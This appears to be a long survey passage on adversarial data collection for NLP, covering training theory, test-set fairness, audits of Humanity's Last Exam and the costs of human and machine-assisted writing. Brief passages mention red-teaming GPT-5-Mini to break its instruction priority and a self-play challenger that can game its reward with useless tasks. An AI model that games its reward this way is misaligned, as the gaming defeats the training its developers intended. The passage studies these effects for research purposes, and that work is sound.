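The simulations make the floor more believable, but their networks were tiny compared with the models in the human studies, with 40,000 weights for images and 120,000 for text. The first networks reached only 73% and 68% accuracy on their original training data. A large pretrained network can fit its training examples much more closely, which should lower ε and therefore the floor. The simulated "writers" also drew on a fixed pool of examples, and the networks were scored on that same pool. The simulations therefore cannot show whether new adversarial sentences help a model with sentences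 it has never seen, which was the main question in the 20-round experiment.

### Comparison with the 20-round experiment

In that experiment, dynamic data kept improving the model long after the third round. This is consistent with the theory, which sets a floor on error only for the worst case. Most sequences of rounds could get below that floor, and a model could also improve for many rounds before reaching it.

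The experiment's error stayed well above the theoretical floor. It ended at 15.6%, while the floor, ε²/8, cannot exceed 12.5% even for a learner that gets everything wrong (ε = 1). Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was beginning to level off. Shirali and colleagues offer their theory as a causal explanation for bottlenecks in empirical work, but their floor is too low to explain this plateau. Forgetting may still have contributed, as may label errors or the small number of passages.

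The two studies also measure different things. Wallace and colleagues evaluated one retrained model after each round, with no vote. For a single classifier, the theory guarantees only that the error on the starting data is at most (t + 1)ε, a bound that rises with t. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 30% for the third classifier and 100% for the tenth, so by then it guarantees nothing. Their models improved, so fine-tuning RoBERTa evidently does not behave like the worst learner the theory allows.

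The assumption of unlimited data matters even more. In the theory, standard collection stops helping after the first classifier because the learner already has the full distribution D₀, so more examples from it add nothing. Because the theory doesn't include sample sizes, it cannot reproduce the early lead of standard data in the experiment or predict when such a lead will end.

The starting data were also a poor match for the test. Before training on any of the new hypotheses, ALBERT scored 69.1% on the expert test, below the 90% or more that RoBERTa achieves on SNLI and MultiNLI. This suggests a d of at least about 0.2, which would make the term 8εd alone 16% at ε = 0.1. The guarantee of order ε² after three classifiers does not apply when d is that large.

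The theory shows that perfect writers and endless retraining may eventually remove every error but are not guaranteed to. The experiment shows that gains do not always end after three rounds, but Shirali and colleagues did not prove that they do. A single run cannot refute their worst-case lower bound on error, and that bound does not show that standard data would have been the better purchase.

Researchers could test this more directly with little effort, because Wallace and colleagues released their models as well as their data. They could run the 20 models from the dynamic arm on the expert test and count the examples that nearly all of them get wrong. If this shared set of errors persisted while each model's other errors changed, the result would look much like the case in the proof. If the set shrank steadily, forgetting would be less of a concern.

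### Procedures that remember

The floor exists because the learner can keep getting an example wrong no matter how many earlier classifiers have missed it. Boosting, an older technique for combining classifiers, prevents this by increasing an example's weight each time the combined classifier does badly on it. In the 800-example case, example 1 would gain weight until it made up more than 10% of the data, and the learner would then have to get it right.

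Shirali and colleagues show that a version of boosting with writers would have an error of at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2) after t updates. At ε = 0.1, this bound falls below the 0.125% floor after 21 updates. However, the writers would have to supply examples from the whole distribution in exactly the right proportions, including many that the classifier already gets right. People cannot do this, although they can find errors. A project could still use part of the idea by adding extra copies of any verified example that several successive targets have missed.

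Later theories reach more optimistic conclusions by assuming that the learner never forgets. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that proposes a classifier, receives one counterexample with its correct label, and proposes another classifier that fits all the counterexamples so far. The number of guesses it needs depends on how the counterexamples are chosen. Suppose exactly one of n items is positive and the learner has to guess which. An unhelpful opponent can always reply that the guessed item is negative, which rules out only one possibility and can force n − 1 guesses. If the counterexample is instead chosen at random from the two items on which the guess and the truth differ, it reveals the answer half the time.

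Braverman and colleagues show that when counterexamples are random, the learner can choose its proposals so that each counterexample has at least an even chance of eliminating half the remaining candidates. With 1,024 candidates, about 20 rounds are enough on average. Their general result covers any "symmetric" source of counterexamples, one that would pick the same example if the proposal and the truth were swapped. For such sources, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. This dimension is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates.

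A writer who submits the simplest sentence that the target gets wrong would be symmetric in this sense, but one who prefers sentences that the target wrongly labels as entailed would not. The bigger obstacle to applying the theorem is that fine-tuning does not guarantee that a network will fit every earlier example, and the theorem requires a finite set of candidates that the learner can reason about.

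Majumdar and Chavan (2026) make the role of memory explicit in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* by assuming that every repair is permanent. In their model, an AI system faces N possible attacks, and in each round testers find any given unrepaired attack with probability at least p. The chance that any attack remains unrepaired after t rounds is then at most N(1 − p)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. With 1,000 attacks and p = 10%, 100 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having repaired them all. After 20 rounds, up to 122 could remain on average.

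The assumption that repairs are permanent fails in the 800-example case, and Majumdar and Chavan note that later fine-tuning can undo earlier protection. They also prove a weaker result for a set of attacks that keeps growing, for example because a system accepts increasingly long inputs. Each attack is eventually repaired, but there may never be a time when all of them are. Natural language is probably closer to this growing set, because writers can always compose a longer sentence.

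None of these results accounts for writers who pursue their own interests. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) examines that problem with two machines, a challenger that sets programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds at some intermediate rate. A clever enough challenger can reach that rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, and the solver then stops improving. The same could happen with paid writers, because verifiers can reject wrongly labeled examples but can't reject correctly labeled ones that teach the model nothing.

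## Using adversarially written examples as a test set

Adversarial examples can be used to test models as well as to train them. A test set of examples that fooled a good model is appealing because it leaves plenty of room for improvement. But its contents depend on which model the writers were trying to fool, and this can distort comparisons between models.

### A test made of one model's errors

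If a test contains only questions that a model got wrong, that model scores zero on it, however good it is. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that anyone could build such a test for any imperfect model. The scores of other models depend on how many of the target's errors they share:

score on the test = 1 − (share of the target's errors that the model also makes).

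This formula does not include overall accuracy. Suppose three hypothetical models each answer 80 of the same 100 questions correctly. Model A gets questions 1 to 20 wrong. Model B, which has a similar design, gets 1 to 15 and 21 to 25 wrong. Model C, which has a different design, gets 1 to 5 and 26 to 40 wrong.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
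| The 20 that A got wrong | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| The 20 that B got wrong | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| The 20 that C got wrong | 75% | 75% | 0% |

The models are equally accurate, but the choice of target puts C either far ahead or last.

Suppose the developers of A fix half of its errors and introduce no new ones. The improved model answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly, more than any of the others, yet it scores only 50% on the test made of A's errors, well behind C. Bowman and Dahl warn that such tests reward models for being "different without being better". A developer could deliberately avoid the target's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes. Those mistakes would not lower its score, because the questions that reveal them are not in the test.

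If a test set keeps only the written examples that fooled the target model, the model is guaranteed to score zero, just as if its errors had been picked from a fixed list. A project can avoid this by including every verified example, even those the target got right. The target's score is then its accuracy on those examples during collection. The target is still at a disadvantage against other models because the writers saw its predictions and looked for its weaknesses specifically.

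### How much rankings change

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of the target with 18 pretrained models. Paying people to write a separate test against each one would have been very expensive, so they mainly used AFLite, the filtering algorithm that discards predictable examples. They applied it to the validation sets of two inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice datasets about common sense:

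1. Fine-tune one of the 18 models on a small part of the training data and use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
2. Use AFLite to remove the easy validation examples, training its simple classifiers only on training data.
3. Fully fine-tune all 18 models on the unfiltered training data and test them on what remains.

They did this with each of the 18 as the filtering model and averaged over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

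Filtering with a stronger model produced a harder test. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also depended on which model did the filtering. Stronger models still tended to score higher on the multiple-choice datasets, but the strongest filters disrupted that order on the inference datasets.

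Some of this instability is noise. On the inference datasets, the strongest filters left all 18 scores within a range of about ten points, with an average gap of 0.6 points between adjacent scores. A score of 40% on a 1,000-example test has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many adjacent scores would switch order by chance even if the filter were perfectly fair.

When models were each tested on examples filtered using that same model, nearly all ranked several places lower than on the unfiltered test set. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose in the ranking, so noise does not explain the drops.

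#### Examples on which people disagree

SNLI and MultiNLI include five people's labels for each validation example. Average agreement among these people on the examples that remained after filtering nearly always fell as the filtering model became stronger. Agreement was high on the examples that the filter removed immediately, whichever model was used.

The remaining examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement rates don't show which. In all three cases, which model scores highest depends on a small number of disputed labels. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these examples and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. If 60% of people say "entailment" and 40% say "neutral", a model would get credit for predicting that split rather than for guessing the majority. This format would also suit human-written sets, where selecting examples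 that models get wrong similarly raises the share of wrong labels.

#### Examples that people wrote

Phang and colleagues' only human-written tests were the existing rounds of *Adversarial NLI* and the three AdversarialQA sets. They trained the models only on ordinary data and tested them on each set. About half of the models performed at chance on the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, and most did on the second and third, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa, the target in those two rounds, scored clearly below chance. On AdversarialQA, questions written against stronger targets were harder for nearly every model.

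This is much weaker evidence of unfairness than the filtering experiment provides. Human writers had targeted only two of the 18 networks, BERT and RoBERTa, and stronger models still generally did better on the human-written tests. It is reasonable to distrust a target's score on such a test, but there is little evidence that the test misranks the other models.

### The skills that drop out

Bowman and Dahl also object that an adversarial test can leave out skills that the target model has already mastered. Suppose 300 of 1,000 ordinary questions involve negation. The target model gets 1% of these wrong and 20% of the other 700, for a total of 3 + 140 = 143 errors. In a test made from these errors, only about 2% of the questions involve negation. A new model that fails half of all negation questions would lose 15 points on the ordinary questions but about one point on the adversarial test.

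Bowman and Dahl want a good score on a benchmark to imply good performance on the whole task. A test set built around one model's weaknesses cannot support that inference, because it can leave out skills that the model already has but that still matter for the task. They count Dynabench among the methods with this flaw.

Their own requirements also give a reason to want hard questions. They estimate that a few thousand examples can reveal an improvement from 80% to 81%, while an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The true multiple is probably closer to ten, because two models that are nearly always right also disagree on fewer questions, which makes a small difference easier to detect. Even so, tens of thousands of carefully checked examples are expensive, and a smaller set of hard ones could work as well if it covered the task.

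In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues anticipate several of these problems and propose using multiple target models, collecting data over repeated rounds, and keeping ordinary tests.

#### Several targets

The benefit of using several target models depends on the rule for combining them. In the invented example, 40 questions fool at least one of the three models. Each model answers half of these correctly, so a test made of all 40 gives the three models the same score. If a question had to fool all three, only questions 1 to 5 would qualify, and every model would score zero.

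Both rules are unfair to the targets when a new model is tested. A fourth model that also answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly, but misses questions 41 to 60, would score 100% on the 40-question test. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for future models, but assume that a varied group of fairly good models is a reasonable approximation. That may be true for errors that most models share, but not for errors that only new models make. Using several targets makes comparisons among them fairer but does little to solve the coverage problem.

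#### Repeated rounds

Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on every round, perhaps with less weight on the older ones, and expect writers to correct any bias eventually by exploiting whatever weakness remains. This works if the writers get to write examples against the model that has the weakness. If it cannot handle negation, for example, they would soon notice, and the next test would contain plenty of negation. But if people only score the model on the existing rounds, the weakness could go unnoticed.

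Averaging over more rounds does not necessarily make a comparison between models fair. RoBERTa was the target in two of the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI* and BERT in only one, so the average puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage. The theory of repeated rounds also does not guarantee that every weakness will eventually disappear.

#### Ordinary tests alongside

The most convincing proposal is to report adversarial scores alongside scores on good ordinary tests, preferably with naturally occurring examples. An ordinary test would expose the model that fails at negation, and it would rank the improved version of A above C. Reporting both scores also shows how a model performs on average and how it performs when somebody is looking for errors.

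Using an ordinary test alongside the adversarial one is largely a concession to Bowman and Dahl's point, since the ordinary test supplies the coverage. It also brings back the problems that led people to adversarial collection, such as annotation artifacts and scores too close to the maximum to separate good models. There is no obvious rule for choosing between two models when each scores higher on one of the tests.

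Bowman and Dahl oppose some forms of adversarial evaluation, but they suggest periodic competitions in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. People attack every system directly, so no system is tested on examples chosen because they fooled another. The experiment that randomly assigned new writers to different versions of RoBERTa was a small contest of this kind. The drawback is that every new model needs new writers, whereas rerunning a fixed test takes almost no work.

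### Hard for models, easy for people

An adversarial example is supposed to be one that people get right, and a test can lose this property as models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore to track it. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person or model and the difficulty of each question from the same table of answers. The probability of a correct answer is

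1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the skill of whoever answers, θ is the difficulty of the question and γ measures how sharply the question separates the skilled from the unskilled. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. On an ambiguous question, γ is close to zero and everybody has about an even chance, however skilled they are.

The score of a question is then

AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) · (1 + discriminability).

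- The margin is the probability that a typical above-average person answers correctly, minus the same probability for a typical above-average model.
- Disagreement measures how much this probability varies among the most skilled people. It lowers the score of questions that even experts do not answer consistently.
- Discriminability reduces to 1 − exp(−γ) for this kind of curve, so it rises from 0 towards 1 as γ grows.

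On a question with θ = 0 and γ = 1, people with a skill of 1 answer correctly 73% of the time and models with a skill of 0 do so 50% of the time, a margin of 0.23. With a disagreement of 0.05 and a discriminability of 0.63, the score is 0.23 / 1.05 · 1.63 = 0.36. If new models reach a skill of 2, they answer correctly 88% of the time. The margin becomes −0.15 and the score −0.23, so the same question is no longer adversarial.

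Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, using answers from people and ten models, the latest from 2024. AdvQA is their own set of 182 questions by trivia writers. TrickMe contains the quiz questions from *Trick Me If You Can*, FM2 contains claims for fact-checking, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that need two steps.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability |
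|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

TrickMe had the highest score when measured against 2020 models, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, which means skilled models do better on them than skilled people. Bamboogle's questions all follow much the same two-step pattern, so a model that learns the pattern can answer most of them.

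AdvScore is useful for deciding when to retire a test, but less so for comparing datasets. "Above average" is relative to the people who answered. AdvQA was answered by eight teams of trivia experts as well as online workers, while Bamboogle was answered only by online workers. Experts would probably have raised Bamboogle's margin. AdvQA also dates from 2023, so its small decline is weak evidence of how much it will decline later. When a question has a negative margin, the discount for disagreement raises its score toward zero instead of lowering it.

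The measure needs new model answers every year and many human answers. Without the human answers, a falling model score could mean either that the test is hard in an interesting way or that its questions are bad.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert questions, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. It uses fixed target models, as in static adversarial collection, but drops the requirement that an ordinary person can find the answer. Many questions need graduate-level knowledge. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in hummingbirds supports.

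For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each submitted question on several leading models. Questions with a short exact answer went on to expert review if the models failed to answer them, as did multiple-choice questions on which the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds.

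The screen lets through almost any question with a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer, nearly all of those 3,500 would pass, making up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed the screen. The reviewers would have to find them among questions that few people can check.

#### Audits of the answers

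Later checks suggest that many errors got through. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's organisers partly replicated this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. A question about metal fatigue, for example, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

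In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The revised and unsettled questions, about three quarters of the total, do not necessarily have wrong answers. The audit also looked for flaws in the explanations that accompany the answers, and some of the unsettled questions need expertise that the reviewers did not have.

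The change in scores allows a better estimate of how many items were wrong. Across eight models, average accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up between 18% and 33% of the exam, and a perfect model would have scored about 67% to 82% on the original.

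The revision may have its own bias. Zhai and colleagues, who work at the language model developer Alibaba, had models attempt each question eight times and used the results to find suspicious answers. Human experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to recheck an answer that differed from the models' answers than a wrong answer that matched them.

#### Scores in 2026

In June 2025, every reported score on the exam was below 30%, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, describes the set as half reasoning and half knowledge. In October, the firm replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-6.2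 Astra 72.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 71.3% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%.

Better answer keys explain only a small part of this rise. If 18% to 33% of the original questions were faulty, a score of 30% corresponds to between 36% and 45% on the sound ones. The rest of the rise to 80% must come from better models, unless the 1,000 selected questions are much easier than the others. Screening questions against 2024 models kept scores low for less than two years.

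The initial scores were low partly because the questions had been screened using models, so the scores overstated how far models were from expert knowledge in general. Unscreened expert questions would have given a fairer starting point. They would also show whether successors of the screening models are still at a disadvantage to other models, as the filtering experiment suggests they might be.

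### Older tests and easy questions

The first large language models did poorly on *Adversarial NLI*. Kiela and colleagues cite GPT-3, which scored barely above chance with a few examples in its prompt, as evidence of how far models were behind people. By 2021, the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance on all three rounds without adversarial training. The test is no longer one of the main measures of progress. Neither *Adversarial NLI* nor AdversarialQA is among the nine tests in the October 2026 index from Artificial Analysis, and 60% of the index now depends on private questions or answers. Both older datasets have been public for years, so a high score today could partly reflect memorization.

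*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that are simple to explain, easy for people to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, so as an ordinary test it has little room left to show improvement.

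The prompts come in families of four, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model succeeds on all four. The five best models averaged 85.8%. Much of the drop from the success rate on single prompts is expected, because four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time all succeed only 89% of the time. But a person who relies on a model for many small tasks also becomes more likely to encounter a failure with each added task. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than on text.

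## Writing against stronger models: cost, expertise and machine help

People who keep writing against better and better models have to make more failed attempts for each success. If an attempt costs c and writers fool the target at a rate f, then

cost per verified error = c / f.

The table assumes that every attempt costs $0.50.

| Fooling rate | Attempts per verified error | Cost per verified error | Cost of 1,000 errors |
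|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $2.50 | $2,500 |
| 10% | 10 | $5 | $5,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 2% | 50 | $25 | $25,000 |

If the share of attempts that fool the model falls from 20% to 2%, each error costs ten times as much to collect. The cost rises faster as the rate gets lower. At 50 cents per attempt, a drop from 20% to 19% adds 13 cents per error, while a drop from 3% to 2% adds $8.33.

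In question answering, the rate at which writers fooled models fell by about this much in 2021. Writers fooled a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 20.7% of the time in the randomized test described earlier. Later that year, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) targeted an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-written questions. Writers fooled it with 1.86% of their questions, and each verified error took about 81 minutes of writing. Stricter checking probably explains some of the difference between the two rates.

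The formula probably understates the increase, because writers also spend longer thinking about each attempt against a stronger target. Verifiers have to check more apparent errors to find each genuine one. If writers mislabel 5% of their examples, that number rises from about 1.2 at a fooling rate of 20% to about 3.4 at 2%. Writers who depend on bonuses also earn less. At the rates in the randomized test ($0.20 per question and $0.50 per confirmed error), a writer earns an average of $0.30 per question when the fooling rate is 20% and $0.21 when it is 2%.

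Large language models show the same trend. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers tried to make GPT-5-Mini violate the order of priority among its instructions. Extra robustness training cut the workers' success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%.

Cost per model error is the right measure for a test set made up of examples the model gets wrong. A training set can also include valid examples that failed to fool the model, so cost per valid example matters more there, and it rises much more slowly as models get stronger.

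### What trained annotators achieved

One response is to hire better writers. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their entry in a shared task, a contest in which each team wrote 100 questions on Dynabench. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They wrote against one of the best question-answering models of the time, which stayed fixed throughout.

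The annotators fooled the model with 45 questions and failed with 43. On another ten, the model was wrong but the word-overlap rule counted its answer as correct. For example, when asked what Eric Fellner was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the passage was about a sequel to that film. Four of the seven words in the annotators' answer match, so F1 is 73%, above the 40% threshold. The last two questions failed because the annotators had highlighted the wrong answer. These counts are from before any outside verification.

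The annotators worked alone for about half the questions and together for the rest:

| | One annotator | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 49 | 37 | 14 |
| Fooled the model | 21 (43%) | 19 (51%) | 5 (36%) |
| Paid time per success | 26 min | 46 min | 74 min |
| Time by the clock per success (derived) | 26 min | 23 min | 25 min |

Each success took about the same elapsed time however many people were in the session, so each extra person mainly added to the labor cost. Romero Diaz and colleagues call pairs almost as efficient as single annotators, which doesn't fit their own figures for paid time. They also argue that the work was less tedious in pairs.

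All three also rated, from 0 to 3, how confident they were that each question would fool the model. Their ratings correlated only weakly to moderately. Even with their training, they disagreed about what the model would get wrong, which may be why the joint sessions involved so much debate.

An expert working alone took about a third as long to find a model error as the online workers in *Models in the Loop*, who needed 81 minutes. At that rate, a project could pay experts up to three times as much per hour without spending more per error. The comparison is rough because the experts could skip unpromising passages and nobody had yet verified their successes. The experts also spent 11 minutes on each question, compared with about one minute for the online workers, so patience may explain the difference as much as expertise does.

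The lone annotators' success rate rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and finally 61%. They kept track of what worked, such as questions that ask for both a "what" and a "why", and could reuse it because the model stayed fixed. If somebody had retrained the model between sessions, part of that knowledge would probably have gone out of date.

Many of the successful questions were unnatural. One begins, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", and goes on for another 17 words. A model's failure on such a sentence is weak evidence of how it handles the questions people normally ask. Romero Diaz and colleagues propose adding a naturalness score to the writing interface. For AdvQA, Sung and colleagues rewarded writers according to AdvScore, which at least removes the incentive to write questions that also confuse skilled people.

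### Synthetic questions

A program can also imitate the questions that people have already written. The pipeline in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* works like this:

1. Take passages from Wikipedia.
2. Use a model to mark stretches of text that could serve as answers.
3. For each answer, generate a question with BART, a text-generating network fine-tuned on questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA.
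4. Run six question-answering models on the question. Keep it if at least five give the intended answer. If not, but at least two agree with each other, use their answer instead. Discard the rest.

The last step removes a lot of faulty questions, though presumably some of the hardest good ones as well.

The researchers generated 314,811 questions about SQuAD's passages. They trained RoBERTa on these, then on the human-written questions. The table gives F1 on the three AdversarialQA test sets and the rate at which new, randomly assigned writers fooled each version of the model.

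| RoBERTa trained on | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same plus 1.5 million more, on other passages | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The synthetic questions raised the test scores by only two to five points but halved the fooling rate. Adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD had greatly raised the test scores but made the model only slightly harder for live writers to fool. Fixed adversarial tests are evidently a poor guide to how hard a model is to fool. The extra 1.5 million questions left the test scores about the same, but writers fooled that version more often. Some of this difference may be chance, but there is no sign that more generated text kept helping.

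Synthetic data could not replace the human-written questions. The best model trained only on synthetic data scored lower than the one trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, by 2.2 points on the BiDAF set, 6.6 on the BERT set and 8.3 on the RoBERTa set. The generator also needed ordinary questions in its training data. When it was trained only on adversarial questions, a manual check found faults in seven to nine of every 30 questions it generated, usually because the question did not match its answer. When SQuAD questions were added to the training data, the check found faults in two of 30.

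Improving the model makes the next round of human writing more expensive. At the pay rates in this test, each confirmed error cost about $1.64 against the model trained without synthetic data and $2.77 against the model trained with it, excluding the cost of checking.

### Suggestions for writers

Bartolo and colleagues gave human writers an assistant that suggested questions. After highlighting an answer in the passage, the writer could request a suggested question, then accept, edit or ignore it. In some versions, the assistant also suggested the answer. Writers first saw the generator's most likely questions, those the target model answered worst, or those on which the target model was least certain, depending on the version.

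Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the experiment and collected 2,000 valid questions from each, whether or not the questions fooled the target model. They then trained a separate ELECTRA model on each set. The table lists six versions that show the main results, with F1 scores in the last three columns.

| Version | Median time per question | Fooling rate | Time per verified error | BERT set | RoBERTa set | MRQA average |
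|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no assistant | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 192 min | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Standard, likeliest questions | 37.5 s | 0.62% | 145 min | 25.3 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Standard, questions the target answered worst | 55.6 s | 4.02% | 29 min | 26.1 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, likeliest questions, with answers | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 16 min | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
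| Adversarial, questions the target answered worst, with answers | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 11 min | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

(In these versions, the assistant had learned from SQuAD for standard collection and from AdversarialQA for adversarial collection.)

The best versions of assisted adversarial writing were 37% faster than unassisted adversarial writing, raised the fooling rate fivefold and cut the time per verified error to about a seventh. Accuracy rose by up to 6.1 points on the BERT set and 3.8 on the RoBERTa set. But no single version was best on everything, and all 15 had a lower MRQA average than unassisted writing. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set nearly closed that gap. The fastest version then averaged 59.7 on MRQA, against 60.1 without an assistant, but scored 43.4 on the BERT set, against 34.1.

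The gains on the BERT and RoBERTa test sets come partly from a match in style. Both sets belong to AdversarialQA, and an assistant trained on AdversarialQA suggests questions like the ones in it. The times in the table also leave out the work of writing those 30,000 questions.

The third row shows why the fooling rate shouldn't be treated as a measure of quality. Those writers had no target model to beat. The suggestions raised their fooling rate to twice that of unassisted adversarial writers, but their questions trained a much worse model.

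Without an assistant, adversarial questions took only 8% longer to write than standard ones, and a model trained on them did better on all 12 MRQA datasets. Kaushik and colleagues had found the opposite on most of the same datasets, and in the 20-round experiment standard data gave better results early on. Bartolo and colleagues kept every valid question and used a much stronger target model, which may explain some of the difference, but they collected only one small dataset per version, so luck could have played a part. Since 98% of the adversarial questions did not fool the target, the benefit is very unlikely to have come from the few that did. Trying to fool a strong model, with a bonus for success, seems to have been enough to make people write more useful questions.

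### Four kinds of help in GAHD

The German hate speech dataset GAHD was collected in four rounds, each with a different way of helping writers, and the target model was retrained after every round. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* compares the rounds by adding 800 examples from each to the same older training data. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the German version of HateCheck, in percentage points from a baseline of 76.8%.

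| Round | Help for the annotators | Examples | Change from 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2,175 | +2.8 |
| 2 | Machine translations of English adversarial messages | 4,134 | +1.2 |
| 3 | Newspaper sentences that the target had flagged as hateful | 3,227 | −2.1 |
| 4 | Difficult earlier examples, to edit until the label flips | 1,460 | +1.3 |
| Mixed | 800 examples drawn from all four rounds | 10,996 | +9.8 |

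The mixture did far better than any single round, and training on its 800 examples gave most of the 12.2-point gain from the full training set of 7,701. Label balance is part of the reason. Three quarters of the second round's examples are hateful and almost none of the third round's are, so training on either one alone biases a classifier towards one label. But the first round was already well balanced and gave a gain of only 2.8 points, which suggests that variety helped too. The effect of each kind of help by itself is less clear, because each was used in a different round, with a different target and more experienced annotators.

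For about two thirds of the dataset, annotators only had to check examples. In the third round, the target model screened a million newspaper sentences and flagged 8,056. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with those with the highest model confidence, and judged 87 to be hateful. An expert disagreed with 40 of those 87 judgments, all 40 of which came from the same annotator.

When the annotators wrote their own messages, they fooled the target 41.3% of the time in the first round, 34.5% in the second and 31.3% in the fourth. So in 2024 errors were still easy to find on some tasks.

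In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) use people only to check texts that programs generate. The programs make small changes to Tibetan texts until a classifier fails, and a changed text enters the test set only if three annotators all rate it 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity to the original. In an English benchmark built with such programs, about 90% of the changes altered the meaning or divided the annotators, and Cao and colleagues found much the same in Tibetan. If one text in ten survives and three people rate each, a usable text takes about 30 ratings. Automatic filters remove some unsuitable texts beforehand, but the checking still takes considerable work.

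### People and a language model against the same classifier

If language models can suggest examples, they might also take over the adversary's role. In May 2026, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They used a fine-tuned ModernBERT that classifies personal stories as true or invented, and which correctly labelled 78% of held-out stories.

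The experiment used 330 people and 330 runs of Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model. Each person or run received one story that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and had to rewrite it so that the label flipped but the meaning and approximate length stayed the same. They had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each. Other people then judged whether the rewrites still fitted a summary of the original. After exclusions for lost meaning, wrong length or failed attention checks, 223 human and 278 machine sequences of attempts remained.

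| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True story relabelled as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Invented story relabelled as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Average attempts to the largest change in confidence | 4.45 | 3.04 |
| Classifier's AUC afterwards (0.86 before) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

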